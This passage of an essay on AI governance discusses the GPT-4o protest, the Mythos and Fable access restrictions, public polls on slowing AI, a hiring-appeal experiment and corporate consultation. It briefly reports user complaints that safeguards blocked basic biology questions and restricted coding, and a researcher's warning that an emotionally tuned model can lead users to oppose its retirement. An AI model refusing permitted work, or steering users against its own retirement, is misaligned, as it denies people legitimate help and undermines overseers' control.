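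*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) makes a stronger case for process. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with words like "forced", 52% did. Expressions of grief had no clear link with lost choice. Lai concludes that taking away choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a protest about rights.

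That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a change on them is already talking about choice, so it isn't surprising that the same post uses the language of rights. Choice here is also partly a matter of outcome, since letting people choose GPT-4o would have given them what they wanted.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest instead as grief over a lost attachment. This interpretation fits the February peak better, but the evidence is too weak to settle the question. OpenAI could have tested it by randomly giving users either two weeks' or three months' notice and comparing how many cancelled their subscriptions.

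### Mythos and Fable: withholding a model and taking one away

A lab may find it easier to restrict a model that people have never used. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws. The company did not plan to release the model generally, but hoped to offer similar models widely once it had better safeguards. Simon Willison, a software developer without access, wrote "I can live with that" and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He had received a clear explanation, but he also hadn't lost anything he was using.

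According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations to the project. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting organisations by the number of people an attack could affect is defensible, but Anthropic set that standard and applied it alone.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards for ordinary users, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including, according to Fortune (2026), its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

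Critics of the order objected to the loss of access and to the process behind the decision. The petition *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, written on behalf of users who depended on the model, called the government's reason for the order narrow. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argued that the government was taking tools away from people who defend software, and asked for policy better grounded in technical knowledge.

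Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but some users soon had new complaints. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that they found basic biology questions blocked and coding tasks more restricted, while others disliked the usage limits. These complaints were about the restored product rather than how the decision was made.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it, so the company on the losing side complied without accepting the decision. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and argued that the power to block a model should rest on a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

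Anthropic may have judged the process harshly because it lost, but its complaint is specific enough to check against the letter. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning. It also reports that chief executive Dario Amodei argued the company's case in several calls with senior officials, so Anthropic did have some voice.

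By November 2026, Anthropic had opened applications for its strongest model to security teams and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other people could use the same underlying model with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. An applicant who fails the vetting is still refused access, but someone who knows the requirements can try to meet them.

### What polls ask about slowing AI

Polls measure whether people like the idea of a restriction, before anyone has imposed one on them. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, surveyed 1,000 American adults for *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a poll on a pause tied to regulation.

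Other polls asked about the speed of AI development rather than a pause. They include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) covered in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Anthropic (2026) had 51,993 Americans pick the three actions that would best ensure AI serves humanity.

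| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Pausing or slowing AI development to evaluate each model release more carefully | 72% support, half of them strongly |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
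| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Which three actions would best ensure AI serves humanity | 27% picked slowing AI development for safety |

Just Capital and Verasight both described a benefit of pausing in their questions, apparently without mentioning a drawback. Just Capital also combined two different policies, pausing and slowing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) likewise found that a majority of likely voters preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules, and the institute says this pattern held when it changed the wording.

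The proportion of people who want a slowdown depends a lot on what other options they are offered. More than two-thirds support one when asked about it alone. But when people in Anthropic's survey had to choose three actions, more of them picked legal liability for AI companies (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%) than picked a slowdown. Support for a slowdown seems broad, but for many people it isn't a priority.

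Surveys disagree about whether heavy AI users are more likely than others to want AI slowed. In Just Capital's survey, 78% of people who use AI every day supported a pause or slowdown, more than in the population as a whole. Anthropic found that people who use AI daily both at work and at home were much less likely than others to want AI slowed or stopped. The surveys took place nine months apart, asked different questions and defined heavy users differently. Just Capital's sample was also small and not randomly selected. If its finding is right, many daily users may support a pause because, unlike the #keep4o protesters, they would keep the models they already have.

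### A pause has fewer losers than a release

Fair process matters most to people who dislike a decision, so it matters less when a lab or government announces a pause that most people want.

Verasight's figures can illustrate this when combined with the invented effects from the earlier example of cancelled projects. In that example, a fair process adds 27 points to acceptance among people who dislike a decision and 6 points among everyone else. If a government announces a pause, 16% of people dislike the decision, and a fair process raises acceptance by an average of 0.16 × 27 + 0.84 × 6 ≈ 9 points. If it refuses to pause, 67% dislike the decision, and the average gain is 0.67 × 27 + 0.33 × 6 ≈ 20 points.

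So a government or lab that wants public acceptance has more reason to explain a release than a pause. This assumes that people notice the release and dislike it. Many who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast will never hear about a particular release, and someone can worry about the speed of AI development and still be pleased with a new model.

People who oppose a pause may be hard to persuade. In Just Capital's survey, 31% of them said that a pause would increase their trust in AI companies and 21% said the same of AI models, but they were predicting their own feelings. Opponents were also more likely than other people to see serious drawbacks. More than half thought it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance (55%) or faced more competition from Chinese models (54%). A courteous hearing would not address either concern, but evidence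 that China would also slow down might.

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 did not obviously change public opinion about how fast AI is moving. In Pew's February poll, 63% of people thought it was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The comparison is rough because Pew let people say they were not sure.

People disagree more about who should be in charge. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 18% chose a coalition of AI companies, and 20% were not sure. A pause could therefore be popular while many people reject the authority that ordered it. Testing this would take an experiment in which everyone reads about the same pause, but the description varies who ordered it (a company, an agency or Congress) and whether there was a public hearing first.

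### Do people value an appeal only because it fixes mistakes?

Research on AI hiring has tested the value of procedure more directly. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, a design called a conjoint experiment. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

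| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request (appeal) | 15.6 |
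| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent organisation checks for bias | 6.8 |

If Thibaut and Walker were right that people want fair procedures because they lead to better outcomes, an appeal should be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. Among 100 qualified applicants, appeals can correct at most 10 rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10%, and at most 30 if it wrongly rejects 30%. If the value of an appeal rose in proportion to the error rate, an appeal worth 15.6 points on average would be worth about 8 points at 10% and 23 at 30%.

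The value people placed on a right to appeal hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The result was similar for the option to ask for a human from the start. People therefore seem to value a right to appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers told participants that an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded. Participants may have doubted that a careless system would run a good appeal, and that doubt would cancel out the extra need for one. Their choices were also hypothetical, with no job at stake.

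The results suggest that users would value a right to human review when a lab's safeguards block legitimate work. Outside assessors may do less to gain their acceptance, since the independent audit had the smallest effect of any feature. But a citizen who fears that a new model will cause a disaster has no blocked request to appeal, so outside evidence about the model may matter more to that person than a right to review.

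People also use systems they think are illegitimate. About 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Similarly, an AI company can't treat subscriber growth as proof that the public accepts its right to decide.

### Consultation and the power to object

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes three such efforts. OpenAI funded research into democratic ways of governing AI, Meta tried citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude.

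A good test of these exercises is whether they changed a decision. Anthropic's exercise did in a small way, because the company later added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's written rules. That principle concerns how a model behaves, not whether Anthropic should release it. OpenAI's grants paid for research on methods, which is different from letting the public decide something.

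Anthropic's survey of 51,993 people is much larger, but in the published results the company does not name a decision that the answers changed. It has also questioned 81,000 Claude users and promised to report on its progress towards its public benefit goals.

Cohen and Suzor argue that consultation is not enough because the company still chooses the participants and the questions, and decides whether to follow the advice. They want people outside the company to have the power to contest its decisions. To do so, those people must be able to organise, get independent information, and appeal to someone other than the original decision-makers. Without that power, a consultation can become the kind of empty hearing that MacCoun warned about.

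The GPT-4o protest supports their argument. OpenAI had not invited users to vote on the model's future, but a few thousand of them organised and got it back, at least for a while. They had more visible influence on a company's decision than surveys of tens of thousands of people.

The same case supports the objection that letting people contest decisions favours the organised and angry, who may not represent the public. Users who found GPT-4o harmful, or simply didn't miss it, had little reason to campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Public pressure that can bring back a popular model could also bring back a dangerous one. Cohen and Suzor accept that some decisions should be less open to challenge than others.

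The best compromise may be to impose a restriction at once and allow a challenge afterwards, as with an emergency halt to training. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends a "credible second look", with impartial reviewers, published deadlines and the power to change both the decision and the rule behind it. A security researcher who loses access to a model could then get a ruling on an appeal within, say, ten days. The public would need a similar right to challenge releases, because otherwise challenges would only loosen restrictions.

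### Who has the right to decide?

Abiri also points out that good procedures can justify how a company uses its power, but not why it should have that power. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasons, yet nobody outside Meta gave the company authority over public speech. Likewise, a lab that follows its safety framework perfectly still hasn't shown why it should have its power. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

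In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit raises the question of whether rival companies may legally slow down together at all, however fairly each reaches its decision. If the subscribers win, labs could find it harder to coordinate a slowdown that most Americans say they want.

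Later that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. Such evaluation does not settle who should decide whether a model is too dangerous.

An elected government has a stronger claim to make that decision than a company does. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey, also described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), thought it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party would do better. The order against Fable 5 also showed that a government can withdraw a model as abruptly as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A law that set out in advance who may stop a release, on what evidence, and how to challenge the decision would help with both problems.
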